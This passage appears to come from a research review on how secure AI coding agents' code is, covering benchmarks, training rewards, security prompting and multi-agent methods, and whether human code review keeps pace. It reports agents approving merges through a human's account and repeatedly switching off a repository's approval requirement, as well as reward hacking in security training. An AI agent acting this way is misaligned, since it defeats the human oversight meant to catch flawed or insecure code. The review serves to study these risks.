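Current agents also reproduce memorized code. *PatchBench* (2026) had models repair known vulnerabilities and estimated how often they reproduced the developers' fix from memory. The estimate averaged 11% of tasks for models that saw only the code around the flaw and 25% for agents with access to the whole project.

However, models do not necessarily use the code they remember. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined ten models' work on existing projects and found that only 1.8% to 5.2% of the steps were nearly identical to the developers' reference patches. When Claude Opus 5.5 received the first 40% of a change, it completed 27 of the sampled changes exactly, but its own solutions to the same requests contained on average only 20% of those lines.

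Recall can't explain the 35-point gap between the two versions of the tasks in Sun and colleagues' experiment, because the agents had the same memory of each project in both. GLM 5.3 mentioned recalling the original code in 64% of its reasoning records, but its results still depended on the neighbouring code. Recall probably does contribute to some failures on benchmarks built from old public code.

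### More code and more steps

It would be natural to expect agents to lose sight of security as a task grows, but in Wu and colleagues' results only the functional rate fell consistently. The fairest comparison uses the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models wrote working code at every scope. Between filling in functions and rebuilding large parts of a project, the share of secure solutions changed as follows:

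| Model | Functions (%) | Large part of the project (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.1 | 42.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 26.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.8 | 21.2 |

With 52 vulnerabilities, each solution changes the score by almost two percentage points, so only GPT-5.6 Sol's change is large. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original design, including its flaw, while an agent building a whole module chooses its own data flow and checks. This explanation would fit the evidence on copying, but they did not test it.

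In SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet's joint rate in SWE-agent fell from 15.4% on tasks where the reference solution changes one file to 3.0% where it changes more than two. This seems to be the opposite result, but most of the fall came from code that did not work. Across all four models that Zhao and colleagues tested in SWE-agent, 28% of working solutions to single-file tasks were secure (58 of 204), compared with 22% for tasks with several files (10 of 45), but the second group is too small to show a real difference.

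Taking more turns did not make the code more secure either. Of the five models that Wu and colleagues ran in Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and secured the most tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks. Within each model, secure solutions took about as many turns as working but vulnerable ones for tasks of the same scope, except that Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 took markedly more turns on their secure solutions to the largest tasks.

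Wu and colleagues conclude that security usually comes from a choice the agent makes while writing the code, not from extra work afterwards. This conclusion reflects how agents currently spend their extra turns. Kimi K3, for example, tested its archive importer without trying a malicious file. The data do not show what would happen if agents spent the same effort attacking their own code.

### Training that rewards passing tests

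Developers often improve coding models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if the functional tests pass and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then

average reward = functional pass rate

The conditional security rate does not appear in this equation, so a model earns no extra reward for making working code secure. It loses reward if a security check wrongly rejects an input that the tests use.

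Developers can add security to the reward, but a model may then learn to score well without writing code that is both useful and secure. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) trained models of up to seven billion parameters with such a reward. Because empty code would always count as safe, the researchers also penalised secure but unusable output and large changes in code length. Training can also go wrong when security is measured poorly. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model was rewarded using scores from either a static analyser or a second model trained to rate security. In both cases, its reward kept rising while its results on new tasks got worse.

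The evidence about leading agents is indirect. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, run in SWE-agent, completed more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its share of secure solutions on tasks both models solved was only 1.3 times as high. They take this as a sign that current training improves functional correctness more than security. But the two models may differ in many ways besides the reward used in training. Wu and colleagues say only that their results "could be" a consequence of training agents to pass tests.

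The differences between weakness families fit this explanation, because a memory error can crash a program and make it fail a functional test, while a leaked password does not stop the program from working. But unstated rules could also produce these differences, so the results cannot separate the two explanations. The rise in the Agent Security League's conditional rate during 2026 shows that the gap can narrow, but not why it did, since developers may have changed the rewards, the training data or something else. To isolate the effect of the reward, a laboratory would have to train two copies of a leading model that differ only in whether secure code gets a higher reward, and run both on the same hidden security tests.

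## What makes agents write more secure code, and does it cost functionality?

A single sentence asking for secure code can nearly double the share of an agent's solutions that both work and resist attack. Written requirements, visible tests, division of labour and special training also help in some settings. Their effect on the functional pass rate ranges from a loss of about a fifth to a gain of about half. None of these methods makes agents' code reliably secure.

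### Two experiments with security prompts

Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of getting Claude 4 Sonnet, running in SWE-agent, to write more secure code on SusVibes. In the first, the agent picked the most relevant security weaknesses from a list and then wrote the code with those in mind. In the second, the prompt named the type of weakness that the task's security tests check for.

| Instructions | Functional (%) | Joint (%) | Conditional (%) |
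|---|---|---|---|
| General security reminder | 57.0 | 11.8 | 21 |
| Reminder, and the agent names the risks first | 50.0 | 14.5 | 29 |
| Reminder, and the prompt names the true weakness | 55.4 | 15.1 | 27 |

The joint gains are five and six tasks out of 186, so they could be due to chance. When the agent named the risks first, some vulnerable solutions became secure, but some solutions that had been working and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected functional requirements and edge cases. Even when the prompt named the true weakness, almost three-quarters of the working solutions were still vulnerable.

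Wu and colleagues got a much larger effect with less effort. They reran four models on the Last Secure Code Benchmark with one sentence added to the prompt, asking for code that meets the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Functional, before and after (%) | Joint, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 → 87.6 | 24.7 → 46.2 |
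| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 → 87.6 | 21.3 → 38.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 → 91.8 | 22.0 → 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 → 70.4 | 18.0 → 19.1 |

For three of the four models, the joint rate rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points and the functional rate hardly changed. About 53% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were then secure, up from 28%.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the two studies is the baseline prompt. Every SusVibes prompt already included a security reminder, so Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of adding further guidance, while Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the reminder itself. Both results can be right if the first mention of security brings most of the benefit. However, Zhao and colleagues report no run without the reminder, so it is impossible to tell from their data how much it had already helped.

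The models in both experiments could explore a project and run commands, so working as agents does not explain the difference. Security prompts can also help models that write a program in a single call. Farinha cites BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, whose joint rate rose from 56.1% to 68.6% when the prompt listed the weaknesses that the tests check for.

Newer models may make better use of a reminder, but the evidence is mixed. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and the three models that gained most are from 2026, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also from 2026 and gained only 1.1 points. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* reports an experiment with nine short Python tasks in which a general reminder raised the joint rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 28.9% to 44.4% but lowered that of Qwen3-32B, a later and larger model, from 22.2% to 11.1%. Nine tasks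 are too few to show a trend, but these results are a reason not to assume that a reminder helps every model, or that it helps newer ones more.

The tasks probably matter too, since GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate with a reminder was less than half as high on the SusVibes tasks in the Agent Security League. Neither paper tests old and new models on the same tasks with and without a reminder, so it is unclear how much the model, the tasks and the starting prompt each contribute.

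A reminder also helps with some weaknesses much more than others. With the reminder, the three models that benefited reached joint rates of about 50% on tasks involving memory safety, file paths and turning untrusted data into program objects. They still failed almost every task involving information exposure or server-side request forgery. A general request for security does not supply a project's own rules, though the security-aware retrieval that Yu and colleagues tested sometimes can.

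### Written security requirements

A reminder leaves the agent to decide what "secure" means for the task, whereas Farinha gave agents specific requirements. His software matches words in the task description to sections of his security manual and returns the requirements for a medium-risk application, such as validating all external input or showing users only generic error messages. The list contains no code, so the agent still has to work out how to meet each requirement.

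One task was to write a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number. The software returned 15 requirements about input and error handling, and the agent then wrote code that rejects any n above 100,000. The code written without the requirements had no such limit, and when tested with n = 10¹⁵, it ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds.

Farinha finished the software and the manual before he first used the benchmarks, and the software received only the task description. The experiments therefore test weaknesses that nobody had pointed out to the agent. On 59 DualGauge tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code passed all the security tests in 44% of tasks without the requirements and 78% with them. Its functional pass rate fell from 42% to 34%. The share of tasks in which it passed both kinds of test rose from 20% to 31% (12 tasks to 18), which could be chance (p = 0.11).

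On BaxBench, Farinha compared the requirements with the benchmark's own prompt that names the tested weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 applications under each condition, each in a single call:

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 26 | 17 |
| Written requirements | 21 | 18 |
| Names of the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 |

The share of working applications that no attack broke rose from 65% to 86% with the requirements, about as high as when the prompt named the weaknesses. Part of that rise may reflect missing results, because at least one security test could not finish for ten of the 28 applications written with the requirements, compared with five of those written without them. In each of two further runs with Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent, the requirements again reduced the number of working applications by five. The number that were both working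 and secure fell by one in one run and by two in the other.

Farinha examined the six tasks that the single-call model completed without the requirements but failed with them. In four, the code was stricter than the functional tests allowed. For example, one requirement led the model to reject login requests with unknown fields. The specification lists an email address and a password, but the test also sends the user's name, so the application refused a valid login. The other two failures were plain mistakes. One program rejected every valid arithmetic expression, and the other used a library that was not installed.

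A list of requirements can also miss weaknesses. In one BaxBench scenario, the attack sends a text pattern that takes an extremely long time to process. None of the 41 requirements that the software returned covered this, and the application failed the test. The application written from the prompt that named the weakness passed.

### Security tests as specifications

A test can specify a requirement more precisely than a sentence can. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications* (August 2026), five models wrote short Python programs for 31 tasks. The researchers split each task's functional and security tests into a visible set and a hidden set, and scored the programs only on the hidden set. The hidden tests covered different behaviours and attacks from the visible ones, so a model could not pass by memorising the examples it had seen.

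In one experiment, the models saw the visible functional and security tests before they wrote any code. The hidden joint rate rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of model and benchmark. It rose in seven of them, with the largest gain for Qwen3-32B, from 22.2% to 73.3%, and fell in two. Functional tests account for part of the gain. On the one benchmark where the researchers showed the models only functional tests, every model's joint rate improved, though by less than with the full set.

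On one set of 11 tasks, the functional pass rate rose from 80.0% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B but fell from 92.7% to 90.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On another set, a small Qwen model wrote working code more often after seeing the tests, but its pass rate on the security tests fell from 74.5% to 56.4%.

In a second experiment, the models wrote a first draft without seeing any tests. The researchers then ran the visible tests and returned the failures, allowing up to two revisions. They compared each revised program with its own first draft, so any change came from the revision. Of 465 drafts, 252 were revised at least once. When the models received the full error logs, 83 drafts went from failing to passing the hidden tests and three went from passing to failing. When they received a shorter report that listed security failures first, 80 went from failing to passing and none went from passing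 to failing. Eight drafts that had worked stopped working after the shorter report, but they were already insecure, so this did not lower the joint rate of code that was both functional and secure.

This kind of feedback cannot start unless a visible test fails. When models saw the tests before writing code, 389 of their programs passed all the visible tests, but 73 of these (19%) failed a hidden test. One program that checked web addresses passed every visible test but failed on addresses with many subdomains or specially encoded characters.

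The hidden tests use new attacks, but the visible tests already show the model which kind of protection the task needs. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can generalise from an example, not whether it would notice a weakness that nobody had mentioned. The tasks were also small and did not include a project to explore. There were only 31 of them, and none of the differences between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

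### Dividing the work among several agents

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MACGEN*, divide the writing of a program among four roles. All four can be the same model with different instructions. They work in this order:

1. A planner writes a step-by-step plan for the required functions.
2. A coder writes a first draft from the plan.
3. A security advisor reads the task, the plan and the draft, and infers which weaknesses are likely. It looks these up in published security standards, turns the advice into guidelines for this task, and checks that they do not conflict with the required functions.
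4. The coder writes the program again, following the plan and the guidelines.
5. A reviewer checks function and security separately and can return the program to the coder up to twice.

Each MACGEN role receives only the finished documents from earlier steps. In systems where the roles share one conversation, they can influence each other too much. Yu, Lee and colleagues describe a functionality reviewer that read the security reviewer's comments, began commenting on security too, and missed an ordinary bug. When the MACGEN roles could see one another's full reasoning, GPT-4o's joint rate on BaxBench was 8.7 points lower.

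On CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in five languages, MACGEN raised the joint rate of six models by an average of 19.6 points and lowered the functional rate by only 0.6. The results for GPT-4o show which roles matter:

| Roles added to the coder | Functional (%) | Joint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 50.4 |
| Security advisor | 74.0 | 66.4 |
| Security advisor and planner | 79.0 | 68.1 |
| Security advisor, planner and reviewer | 79.8 | 70.6 |

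The security advisor produced most of the security gain and all of the loss in functionality, and the planner recovered most of that loss. This suggests that security advice reduces functionality less when the model also has a clear statement of what the program must do.

On BaxBench, MACGEN raised Claude Sonnet 5's joint rate from 42.4% to 61.2%, mostly because more of the code worked. The functional rate rose from 58.2% to 79.3%, while the conditional security rate rose only from 73% to 77%. The pattern was the same for GPT-5.1. The baseline is a single answer from the same model, so some of the benefit may come from having more chances to correct mistakes. A system in which two critics hold a dialogue achieved nearly the same joint rate with Claude Sonnet 5, 59.7%, but MACGEN used about a sixth as many tokens in a test on 25 tasks.

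The advisor has to infer the weaknesses itself, so these results cover risks that nobody had named. But the standards it consults describe common weaknesses, not a project's own rules, and neither benchmark includes an existing project where such rules could matter.

A harness without such a division of roles does not reliably help, at least when the model writes code from a specification alone. *DualGauge* tested Codex, OpenHands and Claude Code on 307 such tasks, and two of the three did worse than a comparable model that simply answered the prompt. It notes that these tasks provide no existing code or tests, so the agents lacked the feedback they normally use. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably help either, and the best model's joint rate stayed below 15% in all three programming languages.

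### Training on security

The methods so far leave the model unchanged. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for security risks. They first compared how GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller open-weight model, solved the same SusVibes tasks. In its working solutions, Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan for the hidden security requirement or test for it.

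They then trained the smaller model in two stages. The first stage used 1,648 examples, many from stronger models. Most were solutions to coding tasks, but 95 showed how to identify security requirements before coding and 110 showed how to write security tests. The researchers compared two methods for the second stage.

One was reinforcement learning. An attempt earned 1 if it passed both kinds of test, 0.5 if it passed only the functional tests and −0.5 if it failed both, with lower scores for missing or unusable patches. If every patch is usable and none passes only the security tests, then

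average reward = functional pass rate + 0.5 × joint pass rate − 0.5

Unlike a reward based only on functional tests, this one is higher when working code is also secure. The model made eight attempts at each task, and training compared each attempt's score with the group's average. If all eight work but are vulnerable, they score the same and provide no training signal. If one is also secure, it scores above the average, and training makes similar code more likely. The method therefore needs a model that already writes working, secure code some of the time.

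The other method gave one copy of the model hints about the vulnerability, such as its type or the likely attack. It trained a second copy, which did not get the hints, to predict each next token as the first copy would. The second copy can learn from this even when every attempt fails.

Wang and colleagues also tested the result on types of weakness that did not appear in the training data:

| Model | SusVibes, 78 tasks: functional / joint (%) | BaxBench, 140 tasks: functional / joint (%) |
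|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 / 7.7 | 31.4 / 10.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.3 / 15.4 | 39.3 / 17.9 |
| Hints | 38.5 / 19.2 | 40.0 / 13.6 |

Both versions wrote more working code and more secure code. On these SusVibes tasks, the version trained with hints produced 15 working and secure solutions, up from six (p = 0.01). On BaxBench, the share of its working solutions that were secure did not change, so its gain in working and secure solutions came entirely from writing more working code. The trained models also raised the score on the ordinary bug reports of SWE-bench Verified from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%.

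The gains were not uniform. On 100 held-out tasks in real projects, the joint rate rose only from 13.3% to 14.0% with reinforcement learning and to 15.3% with hints. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Training only on secure solutions, without the examples of planning and testing, lowered the joint rate on those tasks to 9.3%, although the functional rate rose. The choice of examples therefore matters, and copying safe code does not necessarily teach a model to look for risks.

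Some of the improvement may also come from imitating stronger models, which would not help the strongest models. Wang and colleagues list other security training methods from 2026, including SRCode, which rewards individual tokens, and GoodVibe, which adjusts only the parts of the network most relevant to security. These methods train models to generate code rather than agents that explore and change a project.

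### When security costs functionality

A method that breaks some working code can still raise the joint rate if the conditional rate rises by a larger factor than the functional rate falls. Each row of the next table shows the factor by which each rate changed in one experiment. The tasks differ, so the sizes of the changes are not comparable across rows, but their directions are.

| Method and model | Functional | Conditional | Joint |
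|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the risks first, Claude 4 Sonnet | × 0.88 | × 1.40 | × 1.23 |
| One-sentence reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol | × 0.98 | × 1.90 | × 1.87 |
| Written requirements, Claude Opus 4.5 | × 0.81 | × 1.31 | × 1.06 |
| Visible tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | × 1.11 | × 1.03 | × 1.14 |
| MACGEN on BaxBench, Claude Sonnet 5 | × 1.36 | × 1.06 | × 1.45 |
| SecureVibe with reinforcement learning, Qwen 3.5 35B | × 1.51 | × 1.21 | × 1.83 |

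Instructions that only ask for more security mainly affect the conditional rate and leave the functional rate the same or lower. Methods that also clarify the task, check the program or train the model can raise both. Agents can therefore write more secure code without losing functionality, even with a plain instruction such as the one-sentence reminder.

Some of the measured loss of functionality may also not matter to users. If an application fails a functional test only because it is stricter than the test requires, its owner may prefer it that way.

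## Does human review keep pace with agents?

Agents' output has grown faster than reviewers' attention to it in most settings where researchers have measured both. This matters because no known method makes agents' code reliably secure, so a human reviewer is often the last check before a patch enters a project. Review can be slow, skipped entirely, or shallow, meaning that someone approves a change without examining it closely.

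### A queue near its limit

Review capacity is the number of changes that a team can examine properly in a given time. Suppose a team can review 10 pull requests a day on average, and that both the arrivals and the length of each review vary at random. The simplest model of such a queue treats the team as one reviewer who takes each request in turn. If *a* pull requests arrive per day, and *a* is below 10, the model gives

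mean time from arrival to finished review = 1 / (10 − a) days

| Arrivals per day | Mean time | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Grows by 2 a day |

Going from 8 to 9.5 pull requests a day adds only 19% to the workload but quadruples the average time from arrival to completed review. Reviewers can't get ahead on quiet days, so they need spare capacity to clear the backlog from busy ones, and at 9.5 a day they have almost none. At 12 a day, about 60 pull requests, or six days' work, are waiting after 30 working days.

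Real teams rarely let a queue grow forever. If the reviewers spend half as long on each pull request, their capacity doubles to 20 a day, and the 12 that arrive each day take an average of an eighth of a day each. If the team instead merges four of the 12 without reading them, the other eight take an average of half a day each. Short waiting times therefore don't show that a team is keeping up, because skipped and shallow reviews also produce them.

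### Slow review

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work. Across more than 10,000 developers, merged pull requests rose 98% and review time rose 91%, while the organisations' overall software delivery stayed flat.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company roughly reached the goal in April 2026, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

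The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. If these percentages start from the same period as the count of pull requests, then for every 100 pull requests at the start the company later had 310, divided roughly like this:

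| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of reviews with comments grew about as much as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer wrote about three such reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This is consistent with each person having a fairly fixed amount of attention for careful review. Most of the extra pull requests got an approval without comments or no human review at all. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84% of all pull requests.

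AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging, after adjustment for author, month and size. They drew about 9% more human comments, so reviewers were not treating AI-written code more casually.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Like the revert rates in open-source projects, this is weak evidence about security. The company was also unusually keen to adopt AI tools and set no limits on spending for them, so its reviewers may have been under more pressure than those elsewhere.

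### Skipped review

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the curated part of the AIDev dataset had merged within six minutes. The data covers popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025. Merged pull requests that drew a review or comment, including from bots, took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. Only 24.2% of all the agent pull requests, merged or not, received a formal review.

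A fast merge does not prove that nobody read the code, even though six minutes is too short to read a large change. Pull requests by Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the name of whoever started the agent, and that person may have read the code beforehand. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so any human check is more likely to be recorded. Kraishan found review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's. The overall figures, like other averages from AIDev, mostly reflect how people used Codex.

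Averages also hide large differences between projects. After accounting for the agent, the change and the repository's visible characteristics, Russo attributes to the repository about two-fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stay open. When waits run to several hours, agents' pull requests typically stay open about 2.8 times as long in a repository one standard deviation slower than average as in an average one. For people's pull requests, the figure is about 2.2 times.

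*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories. Most of the agents' pull requests received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. When people took part, they often told the agent what to do next instead of judging the code.

Some of the unreviewed changes were risky. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both a program and the files that control how the project tests, builds or runs it. Such a pull request can weaken the automatic checks meant to catch its own mistakes. Depending on the dataset, 43.1% to 56.2% of the agents' pull requests merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. Those that people reviewed took a median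 of 15.6 to 49.8 hours to merge. People reviewed about 73% of comparable human-written pull requests.

Trust in established team members does not explain the whole difference. Among contributors without permission to change the repository directly, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people. For example, if people in that group had a 75% chance of review, an agent's chance would be about 52%. The results provide little evidence about Claude Code, because the larger dataset lacked the list of changed files for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests.

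### Fewer projects now merge everything unread

All of these open-source figures describe the months when agents were new. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full history of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026 and found that human review of agent pull requests had become more common. The share of repositories with agent pull requests that merged all of them without human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

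Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. Among projects that merged some pull requests unreviewed, 69% of agents' work on tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For people's work, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects triage agents' changes by perceived risk. That would be a sensible use of limited capacity, but these categories don't separate security-sensitive code from the rest. For example, a bug fix can remove a permission check, and a test that nobody read can leave a flaw undetected.

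Whether the reviews are independent depends on how one counts the developer who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the following averages across projects for the whole period, including the early months:

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests (%) | Human pull requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Only the person who opened it or started the agent | 40.1 | 21.5 |
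| One other person | 4.6 | 18.7 |
| Several people | 20.8 | 29.3 |

If the agent is considered the author, a check by the developer who started it counts as independent, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent check, compared with 48.0% of people's. The agents' figure drops to 25.4% if the agent is considered a tool, because that developer is then checking their own work. The stricter count seems more appropriate for security, since a developer who forgot to ask for a permission check may not notice that it is missing.

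*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed activity up to June 2026 in more than 2,000 repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. About 80% of merged pull requests with no detectable AI use had a formal review by another person, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. This gap disappeared when every contributor was given equal weight, so it came mainly from the most prolific contributors.

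The clearest exceptions were 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. Their review rate fell below 30%, although it was typically about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Accounts like these had a review rate of only about 50% even in early 2024, so agents did not create the problem.

### Shallow review

More reviews do not necessarily mean more scrutiny. In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with AI use, and to 46% on the others. Multiplying the growth in code by the fall in comments gives a rough idea of the total number of comments:

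2.83 × 0.36 = 1.02 and 2.83 × 0.46 = 1.30

The amount of code nearly tripled, but total comments may have risen by a third or less. This estimate is approximate because it combines a typical contributor's growth with an average over all pull requests. It is consistent with the results at He and colleagues' company, where the number of comments also depended more on the number of reviewers than on the amount of code.

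In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual reviewers become less strict with experience. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in AIDev. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

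Yu, Jia and colleagues think the pull requests spent more time in a queue and less under active inspection, although the longer wait could also suggest more careful reading. They think the best explanation is habituation, in which reviewers check less after many uneventful reviews. Reviewers seem unlikely to have become more lenient in general, because approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell during those months. Pull request size also seems an unlikely explanation, because it barely changed for the agents.

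Reviewers may instead have commented less because the agents improved. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust agents more would still inspect the code as thoroughly, so a fall in comments points to habituation. But better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. An experiment could separate the two explanations by hiding the same known flaws in early and late pull requests and counting how many each reviewer finds.

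This study is consistent with the rise in review coverage, because more pull requests can receive a review while each review becomes less thorough. The comment counts are weak evidence of thoroughness, since a reviewer can read every line and find nothing to say, or leave five comments about style and miss a security vulnerability.

### What an approval proves

Figures on review are also accurate only if the recorded approvals came from people. Manji (2026) shows in *Who Approved This?* how an approval can be recorded without coming from a person. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds credit-analysis software. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company controls its systems and protects data. It allowed a change into the main version of the code only after an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests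 had passed.

All 263 merges covered by the rule from 3 to 16 October 2026 complied with it. In 71 of them (27%), an AI agent submitted the only valid approval, using Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also showed signs that an agent had helped write it. In GitHub's records, these merges looked exactly like one person approving another's work.

In some of the 71 approvals, an agent passed on a decision Manji had made. In others, he left the decision to an agent that had reviewed the code. The total is therefore not a count of unreviewed changes. Manji kept no record of which approvals were which, so the two kinds can no longer be told apart.

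The other 192 merges were approved from two engineers' accounts. One of the engineers told Manji that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked the agents' findings and made the decision. That is a real human check, but the engineer may miss whatever the agents missed. The engineer also approved two pull requests on condition that a misleading figure be fixed. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

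Shared accounts also let agents change the approval rule itself. In late September and on 1 October, agents repeatedly switched off the approval requirement to merge individual changes, then restored it. On 14 October, an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approval applied to an earlier version, and the required tests did not start until 8 to 11 minutes after the merge. The rule did not forbid this because it covered only the main and production versions of the code. The combined change later received a new approval and passed its tests before entering the main version.

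An approval therefore proves only that someone or something with access to an account accepted a particular version at a particular time. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use. Such an approval would show that a person made the decision, but not that they had read the code. His case is a single start-up with three engineers, so the 27% can't be generalized to other companies. However, any team whose agents act through human accounts can have the same problem.

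The two engineers agreed that they gained little from reading the changes alone and more from testing them against something else, such as real data or extreme values. In one case, a test that passed in the official run failed three of the five times the engineer ran it.

### How often reviewers notice a vulnerability

Controlled experiments suggest that reviewers miss many security flaws even when they read the code. In *Less is More* (2022), 150 developers reviewed a 160-line Java change that let people register for a web service and contained two planted flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly. Some developers received ordinary review instructions, and the others were told to look for security problems.

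| Flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found when told to look for security problems |
|---|---|---|
| Password in the log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 54 of 117 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 73 of 117 (62%) |

The instruction made a large difference, but also giving some of these developers a security checklist had no clear added benefit. Several of those who missed a flaw in an ordinary review said they had focused on other things, such as the code's structure and readability, and others lacked the necessary knowledge.

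In an earlier experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), developers found a familiar flaw far more often than a less familiar one. Eighty developers reviewed code with an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker's text become part of a database command, and 52 (65%) found it. Another 66 reviewed code that failed to check a quantity in its input, and only 14 (21%) found that flaw. The researchers then told everyone who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability. After this warning, 13 more developers found the SQL injection. Seven more found the unchecked quantity, but 45 of the 66 (68%) still had not.

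Reviewers may therefore miss the same kinds of flaw that agents do. The password in the log is a case of information exposure, and agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark almost never wrote working code that avoided this weakness. One planted flaw can't establish a general pattern, but it is a reason to doubt that human reviewers reliably catch the flaws agents miss.

The volunteers in both experiments were reviewing unfamiliar code online. Reviewers who know their project might do better, or they might do worse under pressure from a long review queue. Neither experiment used code written by agents. In accounts collected by Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners disagree about how such code is likely to affect review. Some say its polished appearance makes reviewers less careful, while others say they distrust it and read every line.

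### The cost of reading every patch

Haynes estimates what it would cost to have people review an agent's work. Claude Fable 5.1's September run in the Agent Security League used $672 of computing. A user without the hidden security tests would have to check all 156 working patches to find the 67 secure ones. Haynes assumes that each patch takes half an hour and that an engineer costs $100 an hour, including overheads:

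156 × 0.5 × $100 = $7,800

Review would then cost more than eleven times as much as the computing. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in making human review look expensive, and Haynes presents the time and the hourly cost as assumptions, not measurements. The next table shows how the total changes with other values:

| Time per patch | $50 an hour | $100 an hour | $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
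| 5 minutes | $650 | $1,300 | $1,950 |
| 15 minutes | $1,950 | $3,900 | $5,850 |
| 30 minutes | $3,900 | $7,800 | $11,700 |
| 60 minutes | $7,800 | $15,600 | $23,400 |

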